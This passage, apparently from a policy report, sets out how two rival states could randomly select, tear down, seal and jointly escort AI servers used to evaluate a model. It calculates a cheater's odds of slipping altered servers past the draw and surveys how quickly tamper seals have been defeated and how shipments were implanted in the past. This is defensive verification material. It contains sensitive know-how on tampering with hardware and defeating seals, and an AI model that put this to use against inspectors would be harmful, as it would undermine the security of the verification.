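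The states also have to decide what counts as a unit. MacArthur and colleagues preferred to build a measuring system from modules and draw the modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry to a laboratory. For servers, the equivalent unit is a tray. If each state took apart eight whole Vera Rubin racks, the two would destroy 1,152 GPUs in total. If each took apart eight compute trays, they would destroy 64. But technicians would then have to assemble a rack from trays that had never worked together, and the states would need separate draws for switch trays, power shelves and cables. MacArthur and colleagues add that very small modules are easier to lose track of, which is a reason to draw trays rather than individual chips.

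Unlike the draw, teardown has a deadline, because the model owner should insist that its own laboratory finish before testing starts. Once weights have leaked, the owner can't take them back. The evaluating state could start testing before its laboratory finishes and discard the results if the laboratory finds a problem.

### A draw that neither state can steer

Neither state will let the other pick the random numbers, and neither will trust a machine that the other supplies. Cryptographers solve this problem by having each party commit to a secret number before either reveals theirs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such a protocol for generating the random values that a device at the edge of an AI data centre writes into network traffic. The protocol would work equally well for choosing servers.

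Once the states have frozen the lot, each generates a long random number on its own device and keeps it secret. Each then computes a hash of its number and gives the hash to the other state. A hash is a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. Once both states have received a hash, they reveal their numbers. Each checks that the other's number matches the hash it received, so neither can switch to a more convenient number after seeing the other's.

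They then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they agree, an operation called XOR. For example, if the model owner reveals 101101 and the evaluating state reveals 011010, the result is 110111, or 55 in decimal. The model owner had to fix its number without knowing the evaluating state's, so if the evaluating state's number is random, all 64 possible six-bit results are equally likely whatever the model owner chose. The same holds the other way round, so each state needs to trust only its own device.

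In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer than six bits, because a state could hash all 64 possibilities and see which one matched. A 256-bit number removes that problem and can also seed a published program that shuffles the whole list. Both states run the program on their own computers and compare the output. The first eight servers on the shuffled list might go to the site, the next eight to the model owner's laboratory, and so on.

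One state could abuse the protocol by copying the other's hash, waiting for the other to reveal its number, and then revealing the same number. Two identical numbers always combine to zero, so the copier would know the result in advance. If each state includes its own name in the data it hashes, a copied hash won't match the copier's name and number.

The other abuse, which is harder to stop, is for whoever reveals second to work out the result first and, if it dislikes the result, claim that its computer has broken. If the states then draw again, a cheater with a 28% chance of success in each draw would have a total chance of about 48%. The states could require each side to leave a written copy of its number in a sealed envelope, in plain view, before anyone reveals a number. They should also agree to abandon the lot if a number is missing.

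Dice or a lottery machine would also work if both states could inspect them, and ministers might find them more convincing. But with I/O devices and hashes, neither state has to trust a physical object the other has handled.

### How likely an altered server is to get through

Suppose someone altered a few servers before the states froze the list. The cheater succeeds if at least one altered server goes into use and the other state's teardown finds nothing. Let N be the number of servers in the lot, *a* the number the other state takes apart, *u* the number that go into use, and *t* the number altered. Assume for now that teardown always finds an alteration. The chance of success is then

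[C(N − a, t) − C(N − a − u, t)] / C(N, t)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The denominator counts all the sets of places in which the altered servers could land, and a fair draw makes these equally likely. The first term counts the sets that avoid the teardown group. Some of those also avoid the group in use, which does the cheater no good, so the second term takes them away.

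Suppose that from a batch of 64 servers, eight are randomly chosen for use and another eight for the other state to tear down. If a cheater alters one server, it has a 12.5% chance (8 in 64) of being put to use and the same chance of being torn down, in which case the inspectors catch the cheater. In the remaining 75% of cases, the altered server goes somewhere harmless, unless it is later used as a spare.

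Altering more servers raises the chance that one gets into use, but also the chance that one lands in a laboratory. The best number for the cheater is five:

(3,819,816 − 1,712,304) / 7,624,512 = 27.6%

At that point the inspectors catch the cheater 49.9% of the time. With ten altered servers, the cheater's chance of success falls to 19.2% and the chance of getting caught rises to 76.5%.

| Servers in the lot | Taken apart by the other state | In use | Altered | Cheater succeeds | Inspectors catch the cheater |
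|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 19.2% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| 640 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 640 | 8 | 8 | 53 | 25.2% | 50.1% |

Doubling the teardown to 16 servers makes inspectors more likely to find a single altered server, but that server's chance of going into use is still 8 in 64. If a cheater alters several servers, the larger teardown lowers their best chance of getting at least one into use without any being found, from 27.6% to 17.8%.

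With a larger lot of 640 servers, one altered unit gets through only 1.25% of the time. A cheater who can alter any number of servers still has a best chance of about 25%, almost as good as with a smaller lot, but has to alter about 53 servers to reach it. That means more people who know, and more altered machines in places where somebody may find them. If the alteration is a firmware change that someone can copy to every machine in an afternoon, the larger lot gives less protection than the 1.25% suggests.

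These figures assume that the honest state tears down eight servers. A state that has altered servers will not report an altered one it finds in its own laboratory. If the two states split eight teardown units equally, the honest state would inspect only four, and a cheater who altered eight servers would succeed about 41% of the time. The states therefore need eight units each, or they need to do the teardown together. Joint teardown lets the honest state inspect every unit, but each state would show its rival how it inspects hardware.

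Installed spares count as servers in use. If the site eventually used eight spares as well as the original eight, a single altered server would have a 25% chance of getting in, not 12.5%. To counter this, the states could pick a few more spares at random and take them apart each time they open the store. Tolk notes that random selection for destructive testing can happen at any stage until the equipment has measured something sensitive, so spares that have never held weights or test questions are still eligible.

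The evaluating state might accept a 12.5% chance that a cheater succeeds, because the cheater runs an equal risk of exposure and one altered server among eight may not be enough to falsify a whole set of tests. The model owner has more reason to object. However, the calculation somewhat overstates the risk, since it counts any altered server in use as a success for the cheater. A two-terabyte model is too big for the GPU memory of one Vera Rubin compute tray, so a single altered tray might capture only part of the weights at a time.

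### When teardown misses the change

It is unrealistic to assume that a teardown will catch everything. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking how chips are made and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

If every server in the lot carries the same alteration and each teardown has a 10% chance of finding it, the probability that eight teardowns all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%. Getting that below 5% would take 29 teardowns. Both figures assume that the teardowns are independent. If the laboratory's microscope can't detect the change, all 29 teardowns will miss it.

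Suppose there are 64 servers, of which eight go into use and eight are torn down, and each teardown has a 10% chance of detecting an alteration. The cheater does best by altering about 17 servers rather than all of them. At least one altered server then goes into use 93% of the time, while on average only about two are torn down. The cheater's overall chance of getting an altered server into use undetected is about 75%. The quality of the teardown therefore matters far more here than the fairness of the draw, and a state with a weak laboratory gains little from the procedure.

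*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, describes registering every chip in a batch, using public randomness to pick some for destructive analysis, and assigning the rest to buyers at random. The notes also suggest a way for the states to learn whether their laboratories find 10% of alterations or 90%. The manufacturer could commit to a hidden list of deliberately altered chips, mix those chips into the batch, and reveal the list after the inspectors report. The share of these chips that the inspectors found would be an estimate of their detection rate.

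The participants did not finish a protocol. They worried that asking a manufacturer to make altered chips could open a new route for attack. They also saw that an inspector who has ground a chip away can't easily prove what was on it, or even which chip it was, because the secrets that identify a chip may be gone once it stops working. Sooner or later, one of two rival states would announce that it had found a hidden circuit, and the other would call it a fabrication. The notes suggest doing the analysis in public, like a recount of votes. For servers, this would at least mean having the other state's observers present when the laboratory opens the crate, records the serial numbers and takes the first images.

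Sampling also has limited power to detect rare alterations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector who checks 3,200 randomly chosen records of network traffic will detect, with 96% confidence, misreporting that affects 0.1% of all records. Computers can easily check 3,200 records, but nobody will take apart 3,200 racks, so teardown mainly deters people from altering servers in large numbers.

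### Was the lot ready for them?

The arithmetic is for a fixed number of altered servers scattered through the lot. A vendor or government that knew which lot the states would use could instead alter every server in it, using a change it believed the laboratories would miss. Any server drawn for the site would then be altered. Buying without warning makes such a change harder to prepare, but detecting one is a separate problem.

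Weapons laboratories call this a "blind buy". Tolk, who worked at Sandia, recommended buying all hardware and software for inspection equipment anonymously when possible, including the compilers that turn source code into programs. He also advised buying enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime. For servers, that would mean buying the spares on the same day as the servers, before the vendor knew who the customer was.

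American intelligence agencies have similar rules for building SCIFs, which are secure rooms for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Building one abroad may involve buying materials that the builders can't inspect. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, from ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, allows American citizens with an approved clearance to buy such materials locally if they select them at random. They choose among the available suppliers, typically three or more, and give the chosen supplier no notice. They do not mention the secure room, and they take only what is already on the shelf. They then move the goods securely to guarded storage. Buyers should also avoid returning to the same suppliers so often that others notice a pattern.

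A later edition, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, keeps these rules and allows the practice at diplomatic compounds only as an exception. Both editions also let cleared citizens pick materials for a secure room from the general supplies for a larger building project. Unless they can inspect each item, they may take at most 35% in countries with a low or medium technical threat, and at most 25% where the threat is higher. The rules don't give a reason for these percentages. If the percentages are shares of the stock, though, they serve the same purpose as *u* divided by N, because a spy who had altered one item would have at most a 35% chance of getting it into the room, or 25% where the threat is higher.

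These rules are a precedent for random buying, but they apply to one government secretly buying from strangers. Here, the most likely cheater is one of the two buyers. The model owner can't hide the purchase from the evaluating state, and either state could tip off a vendor. At best, the states can postpone the decision. They could agree on a list of acceptable vendors and warehouses, have teams ready near all of them, and draw the location a few hours before the visit, so that neither government has long to pass on a warning.

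### The man who asked for a random computer

The most detailed account of a purchase like this comes from the cryptocurrency Zcash. In October 2016, six people in different places each generated part of a secret. Anyone who collected all six parts could have counterfeited the currency, so each participant needed a computer that nobody had tampered with. According to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, each computer was new, had never been connected to a network, and had its wireless parts removed before the participant first switched it on. One participant bought his at a random store and destroyed it a few days later.

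Another participant, Peter Van Valkenburgh, describes his visit to the shop in *Oct 21-23 Run of ZCASH Paramerter Generation from DC Station*. The night before, he checked the stock of several chains through a service that hid his identity. He chose a branch only after a colleague had picked him up by car. The shop had 13 of the model he wanted, and he asked to choose one at random. The salesperson was confused, since they were all the same, and would not let him into the warehouse. Van Valkenburgh then asked him to bring out two, and the colleague picked one.

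So the colleague chose between two computers that an employee had selected out of sight. If the employee had been working for an attacker, he could have brought out two altered machines, and it wouldn't have mattered which one the colleague chose. There is no reason to think he was, but the same weakness would ruin a draw for servers if the states sent the vendor a list of serial numbers and waited at the loading dock. The states' own staff have to be in the warehouse, match the numbers to the machines, and watch each one come out.

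The specification also narrowed the choice of shop, because only two nearby, both from one chain, stocked the fast processor that Van Valkenburgh wanted. He went back to the one where he had bought a computer for a rehearsal two weeks earlier. He reasoned that an attacker would not expect him to return and did not know which processor he preferred. Two states buying AI servers would not have the second of these protections, because everyone would know roughly what they needed and how few companies make it.

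The colleague's mother filmed the purchase. Van Valkenburgh filmed the journey home and had to change the camera's battery on the way. The organisers published a lot of evidence, but Electric Coin Company conceded that it couldn't prove to outsiders that the event was honest, because all six participants could have staged it. Rival states are better placed here because they only have to convince each other, and each can send its own people.

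### Finding enough servers to choose from

Finding 64 identical AI racks that nobody has ordered is harder than finding 13 identical desktop computers in a shop. Makers generally build rack-scale systems to order and have to plan around the customer's power supply and cooling. They are also likely to want to know who the buyer is, if only to comply with export rules. For the newest racks, there may be no stock of finished machines waiting for an unknown customer.

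The states could order 64 racks and draw from those, but the vendor would then be building all 64 for them. A random draw would still protect against an employee who altered a few units. It would offer much less protection against a vendor that altered all of them, or a government that could order it to.

A better option might be to take trays from another customer's order. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,390 Vera Rubin racks, containing about 25,000 compute trays. If the two states arrived unannounced and drew 18 trays at random from that delivery, enough for one rack, the chance of picking a single altered tray would be less than 0.1%. For the best chance of success against 18 teardowns, a cheater would have to alter more than 900 trays meant for a commercial customer, whose own engineers might notice. The approach resembles the American rule about taking materials from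 general building supplies. It would require a sale contract that allowed it and a customer who was willing to wait for replacements and whom neither state could have enlisted.

The states could also use older or smaller servers. Machines with eight GPUs are easier to stock and ship than a two-ton cabinet, and resellers may hold some that they bought before anyone planned the tests. Such hardware would run a large model more slowly, but for many safety tests that is only a minor inconvenience, so the states should probably choose the type of server partly by how many are already in warehouses.

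The vendor also has to tolerate the teardown. It can't easily stop buyers from opening machines they own, but it will want to protect its trade secrets, and its software licences may forbid some of the work. The vendor's cooperation would help inspectors, who can only compare one unit with another if they don't have the design files. In return, the vendor might ask for payment and for limits on who sees the images of its chips. It might also insist that its own staff attend, which would put employees of the suspected company in the room with the evidence.

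## Sealed shipment with both parties escorting

Once the two states have seen the result of the random draw, a cheater knows which units will be used and may need to alter only one crate. From then until the site's guards take over, the states rely on seals and their own escorts.

Goods are vulnerable to theft in transit. Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material* quotes an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as saying that transport accounts for more than half of the thefts reported to the agency's trafficking database since 1995.

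### How seals work and how inspectors read them

A seal needs one feature that changes when somebody opens it and another that is hard to copy. If the seal were easy to copy, an intruder could break it and replace it with a copy.

In a loop seal, a wire passes through the container's hasp and both ends lock into a small body. The IAEA has used a copper-and-brass version with unique markings on its inner surfaces since the 1960s. An inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff examine the markings. This process is slow for two states that are waiting to switch on their servers.

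Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) describes seals that inspectors can read on the spot. The Cobra seal uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle, cutting an arbitrary set of strands. The inspector photographs the light coming through the rest and compares the photograph with one taken at the next visit. Anyone who replaced the bundle would have to reproduce the pattern of cut strands.

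Reflective-particle tags work on a similar principle. Flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, sit at random angles in clear acrylic and produce a pattern of bright specks that is extremely hard to duplicate. The glitter on the seals in the 2009 UK–Norway exercise was a cheap version of this. Lining up the tag reader is difficult because the specks look different from another angle. Adhesive seals are easier to use, but Sandia recommends them for 24 hours at most, which is too short for most international shipments.

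All these seals are passive and need no power. They can show that somebody opened a crate, but not when. An active seal sends light through a fibre loop and records each interruption. One older model, VACOSS, stored the time, date and duration of up to ten openings. This is valuable for a joint escort because the time of an opening may show which state could have been alone with the crate. However, an active seal is also a small computer, sometimes with a radio, so it needs its own authentication and certification. The states could limit this problem by fitting active seals only to the outside of crates and removing them before the servers enter the site.

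A seal on a container's door doesn't show whether someone has cut through a wall. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews containers that are meant to reveal such a cut. Some have optical fibres in their walls, and others have an anodised aluminium surface that shows bare metal where someone has cut it. Inspectors can also wrap an awkwardly shaped item in several layers of printed shrink-wrap and photograph how the patterns overlap, or check a metal box with eddy currents, small electric currents that flow differently around a cut or a new weld.

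A vendor's ordinary shipping crate would offer little of this protection, so the states would do better to bring metal cases that both have inspected. Even these have a weakness, since Smartt and Gastelum warn that normal handling can scratch a surface and that inspectors may be unable to see the back or underside. Both problems can affect the underside, which a forklift can scratch.

### Whose seals, and whose photographs

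The model owner and the evaluating state should each fit seals of their own design to every crate, so that neither has to trust the other's seals. If they shared a single design and one state had secretly found a way to defeat it, that state could open every crate.

Each state also needs its own reference images. If the model owner held the only photographs, it could replace one with a photograph of a counterfeit seal. Separate sets prevent this, but a state could still edit its own photograph and falsely claim that the seal no longer matches. To prevent that, the states could exchange hashes of their images as soon as they take them, as they did with their random numbers. An edited photograph would not match its hash. Neither state would have to show the other its images, which matters for seals with hidden markings.

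The seals could hide something, such as a transmitter. Passive seals are simple enough to X-ray, and the states could choose them at random and destroy a sample, as the Norwegian inspectors did in 2010.

The carrier's staff should not handle the seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* discusses a planned Swedish repository that will receive sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel about once a day for decades. To save inspectors' time, the IAEA lets a site's operator either apply seals or remove them, but not both, because an operator who did both could open a cask in between. Two states with escorts beside the crates don't need to delegate either task, because each can fit and remove its own seals while the other watches.

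### How quickly people have defeated seals

The best-known tests of seals come from Roger Johnston, who led vulnerability teams at the US laboratories Los Alamos and later Argonne. He counts a seal as defeated only if someone opens it and then closes or replaces it without anyone noticing at the next inspection.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, tested 94 seal designs from companies and the US government and defeated all of them, using 132 methods and cheap tools that one person could carry. A practised person needed 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to just over two hours. Expensive seals were hardly better, as each extra dollar in price added about one second to the time.

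A follow-up, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), assessed another 198 seals. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) extended the results to 244 designs, 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. The average time to defeat a seal had fallen to 1.4 minutes, and the median to 43 seconds. Working out a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, and half of the attacks needed no more than about $5 of tools and supplies.

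These numbers partly reflect poor inspection, because a method counted as a defeat if it fooled the inspection that the seal's users normally carried out. Johnston and Garcia believed that staff who knew the likely attacks and looked for them would catch far more. But general expertise in tamper detection may not be enough. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined packages, some of which a student had opened and reclosed by simple means, and did statistically no better than guessing.

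*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) counts at least 105 kinds of attack on seals. Several happen away from the crate. An attacker can build a weakness into a seal before delivery, change the recorded serial number, or make sure a door isn't fully shut when the seal goes on. So the states have to guard their unused seals, readers and photographs as carefully as the crates.

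Johnston didn't think this made seals useless, and complained about people who drew that conclusion. The nuclear treaties also give some reassurance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three groups of them and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each had no known major failures. But these systems combined seals with cameras, inspections and intelligence, and Baker found few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is only weak evidence of how well seals work alone.

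The IAEA has moved on from many of the designs Johnston's teams could have tested. Its new passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its parts. Inspectors check it on site with a handheld reader that also logs who fitted it, where and when. In 2025 the IAEA reported that this seal was gradually replacing the old metal one. A new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states. Defence Online's *Fibre Based Optical Seals* shows that the agency was still buying seals in 2026, through a tender with a June deadline. The two states could ask to use the IAEA's designs, though they should assume that a rival intelligence service has studied any seal in wide use.

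Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and delete it when somebody opens the container. An ordinary seal instead stores evidence of opening, which an intruder can hide or erase. One anti-evidence prototype displays a code that changes over time in a way outsiders can't predict. Opening the box reveals the code for that moment and destroys all later ones, so an intruder can't produce the code that the inspector expects. For moving cargo, Johnston and Warner suggest a transmitter that sends a short, secret "all OK" signal at intervals. An intruder who jams this signal causes an alert instead of silencing an alarm. The prototypes had problems with battery life, false alarms and control of the secrets, so the states would have to develop the idea further.

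### What an intact seal shows

An intact seal shows, at best, that nobody used the sealed opening between sealing and inspection, unless they could defeat the seal. It doesn't show what was in the crate before it was sealed.

A seal's value also depends on how long an intruder could have with the crate. A seal that takes two hours to defeat is useful if both escorts check the crate every ten minutes, but nearly worthless if the crate is left alone all weekend. For cameras, Sandia National Laboratories advises taking pictures at intervals shorter than the fastest possible removal of the item. A picture every five minutes isn't enough against attacks with a median time of 43 seconds, so the states would want continuous video. Opening the crate and swapping a tray would take longer than defeating the seal, but nobody should rely on that extra time.

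The states should therefore rely mainly on escorts and use seals as a backup. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top-priority capabilities for which the agency needs outside support. One is tracking transport casks, and assuring their contents, without an inspector present. The IAEA has more experience with seals than anyone else, so if it still needs help with this, two rival states should not plan to ship AI servers unescorted.

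### Shipments that states have opened or added to

This has happened before. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023) recounts how the KGB, the Soviet security service, hid listening equipment in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. From 1976, the implants copied what staff typed and broadcast it in bursts. The Americans didn't find them until July 1984, through an operation called GUNMAN.

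The usual explanation is that the KGB got access to the typewriters in transit, while Soviet customs held them. The embassy's guards and locked rooms protected the typewriters only after they arrived. According to Crypto Museum, the French found a similar device in a teleprinter and tipped off the Americans, who then shipped 11 tons of embassy equipment home for examination.

The United States has reportedly done much the same to others. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 internal newsletter of the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. A photograph showed people opening a Cisco box. The customers had bought the equipment from an ordinary vendor, and the packaging looked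 normal when it arrived.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected were heading illegally for China. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) relays that they tracked only selected shipments under investigation. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside servers from Dell and Super Micro, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). More important for custody, Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that five people in the server supply chain knew of the trackers but did not know who had installed them or where along the route.

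These trackers weren't implants, and there is no suggestion that they read any data, but whoever put one inside a server had opened the server. An evaluating state that found a tracker on arrival couldn't tell what else the same people had done. The states should therefore require both governments to declare in advance any device their agencies have added, including for law enforcement, and should discard any unit found to contain an undeclared device.

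### The journey, stage by stage

The table shows one possible escort procedure, combining the sole-control rule with what is known about seals. "Both teams" means escorts from the model owner and the evaluating state.

| Stage | Who is present | What they record | How sole control could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Both teams and the vendor's packers | Photographs of each open unit, serial numbers of cabinet and trays, seal images | Someone takes a tray away for a last-minute repair |
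| Loading | Both teams and the forklift driver | Each crate's position in the truck, the time the doors close | One team goes to its car while crates wait on the dock |
| Road | Both teams, in the truck or close behind | Drivers, route, stops, shift changes | Traffic separates the convoy, or an escort falls asleep |
| Airport | Both teams, cargo handlers, security screeners | Every move between truck and aircraft, any screening image | The cargo shed admits only its own country's nationals |
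| Flight | At least one escort from each state, and the crew | Seals before the cargo door closes and after it opens | The plane stops for fuel and one escort can't stay with it |
| Customs | Both teams and customs officers | What the officers open, why and for how long | Officers take a crate to a closed room |
| Interim storage | Both teams at every entrance | Entries, and video on each state's own recorder | The landlord has another key |
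| Handover | Both teams and guards from both states | Seal comparison, signed crate list, time of transfer | The escorts leave before the guards take over |

Packing deserves the most time because it is the last chance to look inside before arrival, and the photographs taken then will be the standard for the later comparison. The teams should first check the empty case. In one practical sequence, each team then photographs the unit independently, the packers close the case while both teams watch, and each team fits its seals. If the states use a temporary enclosure like the one from the 2011 US–UK exercise, no unit should leave it unsealed.

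On the road, the teams should seal the crates and watch the truck. Vehicles are hard to seal, as the inspectors found in 2009, but that matters less if people from both states can see the doors. If each state keeps two escorts on watch in three shifts a day, it needs six people, plus cover for illness. At every shift change, the outgoing pair should walk round the crates with the incoming pair and point out each scratch.

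Flying is harder. A cabinet 2.3 metres tall won't fit upright in the lower hold of a passenger aircraft, so whole racks would need a cargo plane, which has few spare seats. The number of escorts might fall from twelve to two or four, and they may be unable to see the cargo during the flight. The risk in the air is small as long as everyone aboard is accounted for and both teams checked the hold before the door closed. The risk is greater on the ground, especially during a refuelling stop in a country friendly to one side. A non-stop charter flight avoids most of this risk. The states could also ship the trays separately in smaller crates, but they would then have more crates to watch.

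Airport security can also open the cargo. Freight on international flights normally has to pass screening or come from an approved shipper, and screeners who can't see through a dense rack on an X-ray may want to look inside. It is better to arrange a joint screening before the crates leave the warehouse and to have the airport authority accept it in writing.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, offers a usable model for interim storage. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment at the point of entry while the inspectors watched. Between inspections, the equipment stayed there in tamper-proof containers, inside a secure room that nobody could enter unless both parties were present. A server warehouse could use the same "dual key" arrangement, with each state putting its own lock on the only door and its own camera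 inside. The laser systems that the IAEA uses to detect anyone entering a storage area, which were installed at five facilities by the end of 2024, might let the teams check each crate less often.

At handover, the escorts should stay until the site's guards, who come from both states, have compared the seals with the escorts' images and both teams have signed a single list. Nobody should break the inner seals until the inspectors who will test the hardware are in the room.

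### A civilian routine that works

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, has kept security modules under shared watch since 2010. These small, tamper-resistant devices hold the cryptographic key at the top of the domain name system. Anyone who stole the key could undermine the signatures computers use to check that they have reached the right address. ICANN keeps the modules at two sites, in Virginia and California.

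Between uses, each module sits in a numbered tamper-evident bag inside a safe. About every three months, ICANN staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony that follows a written script. The person in charge holds the bag up to a camera and reads out the bag's number and the module's serial number. The others check both against the script of the previous ceremony. They then open the bag, use the module's key, put the module in a new bag and record the new number. Some of the volunteers hold the keys to boxes containing the smartcards that activate the module, so staff can't easily run a ceremony without them. ICANN publishes the scripts and recordings.

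A numbered bag is not a strong seal by Johnston's standards. The module is protected by the safe, the guarded room and the cameras around the bag, and by several people from different organisations checking a number that all of them can look up. The practice of reading each identifier aloud and comparing it with the last signed record would transfer directly to crates of servers.

The routine also allows for delay. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for a few days because the lock on a safe had failed and a locksmith had to open the safe. Escorts likewise need to be free to stop a truck, even if that makes the delivery late.

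The comparison is limited because ICANN's volunteers aren't rivals backed by intelligence services, and the module spends nearly all of its time in one place. The module is also designed to erase its key when someone tampers with it, whereas an AI server in a crate has no key worth erasing and no way to detect tampering.

### Export licences and customs

A customs officer can take the crates out of both teams' custody even if the teams follow the procedure perfectly. Governments have a legal right to inspect what crosses their borders, and they have recently had reasons to inspect AI hardware. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent extra customs teams to its major ports to check shipments of NVIDIA chips.

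The licensing rules change quickly. The US Commerce Department published a worldwide framework for AI chip exports in January 2025 and announced the framework's withdrawal in May. In January 2026 it began considering exports to China case by case, for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, which is two generations older than Rubin. One condition was that an independent laboratory in the US test the chips. If the US is one of the two states, such a test would give a company in its jurisdiction private access to the hardware. If we assume that a government and its companies may collude, this counts as sole control. The evaluating state would need observers in the laboratory or an exemption from the test.

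Other consequences for the plan are easy to miss:

- Units for teardown are exports too. If the vendor's government won't license advanced chips for the rival's territory, the rival can't take its share of the sample home. It would have to examine them in the vendor's country or at the site.
- A site in a neutral country may still need a licence, because one of the users is the rival.
- A licence for a fixed number of servers to one address doesn't necessarily cover spares, a redraw or an emergency landing elsewhere.

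The states should therefore apply before the draw for a licence that covers the whole lot, every destination on the list and a reserve. The application should not name the units. If the licensing office needs serial numbers, the states can provide those of the entire lot.

The agreement should include a special clause on inspections along the route. Each country on the route would promise either not to open the crates, or to open them only at the jointly guarded site or in front of both teams. The clause should bind police and export investigators as well as customs, since the 2025 trackers came from law enforcement. The route should avoid countries that won't sign it. This would work better than shipping the crates as a diplomatic bag, which the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects from opening and detention. A diplomatic bag would keep customs out, but it belongs to one state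 and is for that state's official use, so the state's couriers could more easily open the crates without the other party.

### Why location checks don't replace escorts

A tracker that both states know about could help the escorts by showing when a truck has left its route, and a sudden gap in the signal would be a reason to stop and look. It would not show whether a crate was intact, because someone can open a crate without moving it. Satellite positions are also easy to fake, as Johnston and Warner's team demonstrated.

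Lawmakers and chipmakers have worked on checks within the chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had developed optional customer software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from communication delays.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the general method for checking a chip's location. The chip answers messages from servers in several known places and signs its replies with a private key. Since signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

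The larger problem for evaluation hardware is that the method needs a connection to the outside world. The servers are switched off in transit, and at the site the model owner will want no unnecessary signal to leave, least of all from a machine holding its weights. If a licence requires regular location reports, the states will have to negotiate an alternative. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech one, in which inspectors visit, count the chips and set up cameras. This would be easy to provide at a site that both states guard around the clock.

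### When something goes wrong

Some seals will be damaged by accident. Suppose a shipment has 16 crates with four seals each, and each seal has a 1% chance of accidental damage. The chance that at least one of the 64 seals is damaged is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If the parties abandoned every shipment with a damaged seal, they would abandon nearly half of the shipments that no one had tampered with.

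New seal designs can be more prone to false alarms. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia prototype whose contents turn black when air gets in. Of 83 seals made for testing, one changed colour without cause soon after assembly, and four more did when someone threaded the wire. Escorts would notice and discard such seals during packing. Heat is a bigger concern on a journey. Seals kept at 55°C or 70°C for up to four days darkened visibly, though less than opened ones. If a crate stood in the sun beside a runway, its seals might darken enough to make it hard to tell whether they had been opened.

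The states need to agree before departure how to interpret each event that might occur in transit. The most useful question is whether either state could have been alone with the crate, because the escorts can usually answer it from their records. A laboratory may need months to find out whether someone tampered with a server, and it may not be able to tell.

| Event | Both teams kept the crate in view | Either state could have been alone with it |
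|---|---|---|
| Torn or discoloured seal | Photograph it, fit a new one, continue | Discard the unit |
| Customs opening | Compare the contents with the packing photographs, reseal, continue | Discard the unit |
| Road accident | Replace damaged units, continue with the rest | Discard every unit on the truck |
| Diverted flight | Stay with the aircraft, continue when possible | Discard every unit on board |
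| Seal intact, but its pattern doesn't match | Stop the shipment and investigate | Stop the shipment and investigate |

The last row is different because a counterfeit seal, unlike a torn one, can't be the result of an accident. Someone may have mixed up two photographs, so the teams should check that first. If no one did, somebody has probably defeated a seal, and every crate with seals of that type is in doubt.

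After a road accident, rescuers must be free to do whatever is needed, including cutting open a crate. Escorts should never have to choose between helping a casualty and preserving the custody record. If one team goes to hospital and the other stays with the truck, the states can no longer use those servers, even if everyone behaved honestly.

If the flight is diverted, the captain decides where to land, and that might be in the territory of one of the rivals. The escorts should ask to stay with the plane and to keep the cargo door shut. If the local authorities make them leave, the active seals may show whether anyone opened a crate, but the states should still discard the cargo, because a government that controls the airport will have had the time, tools and privacy to tamper with it undetected.

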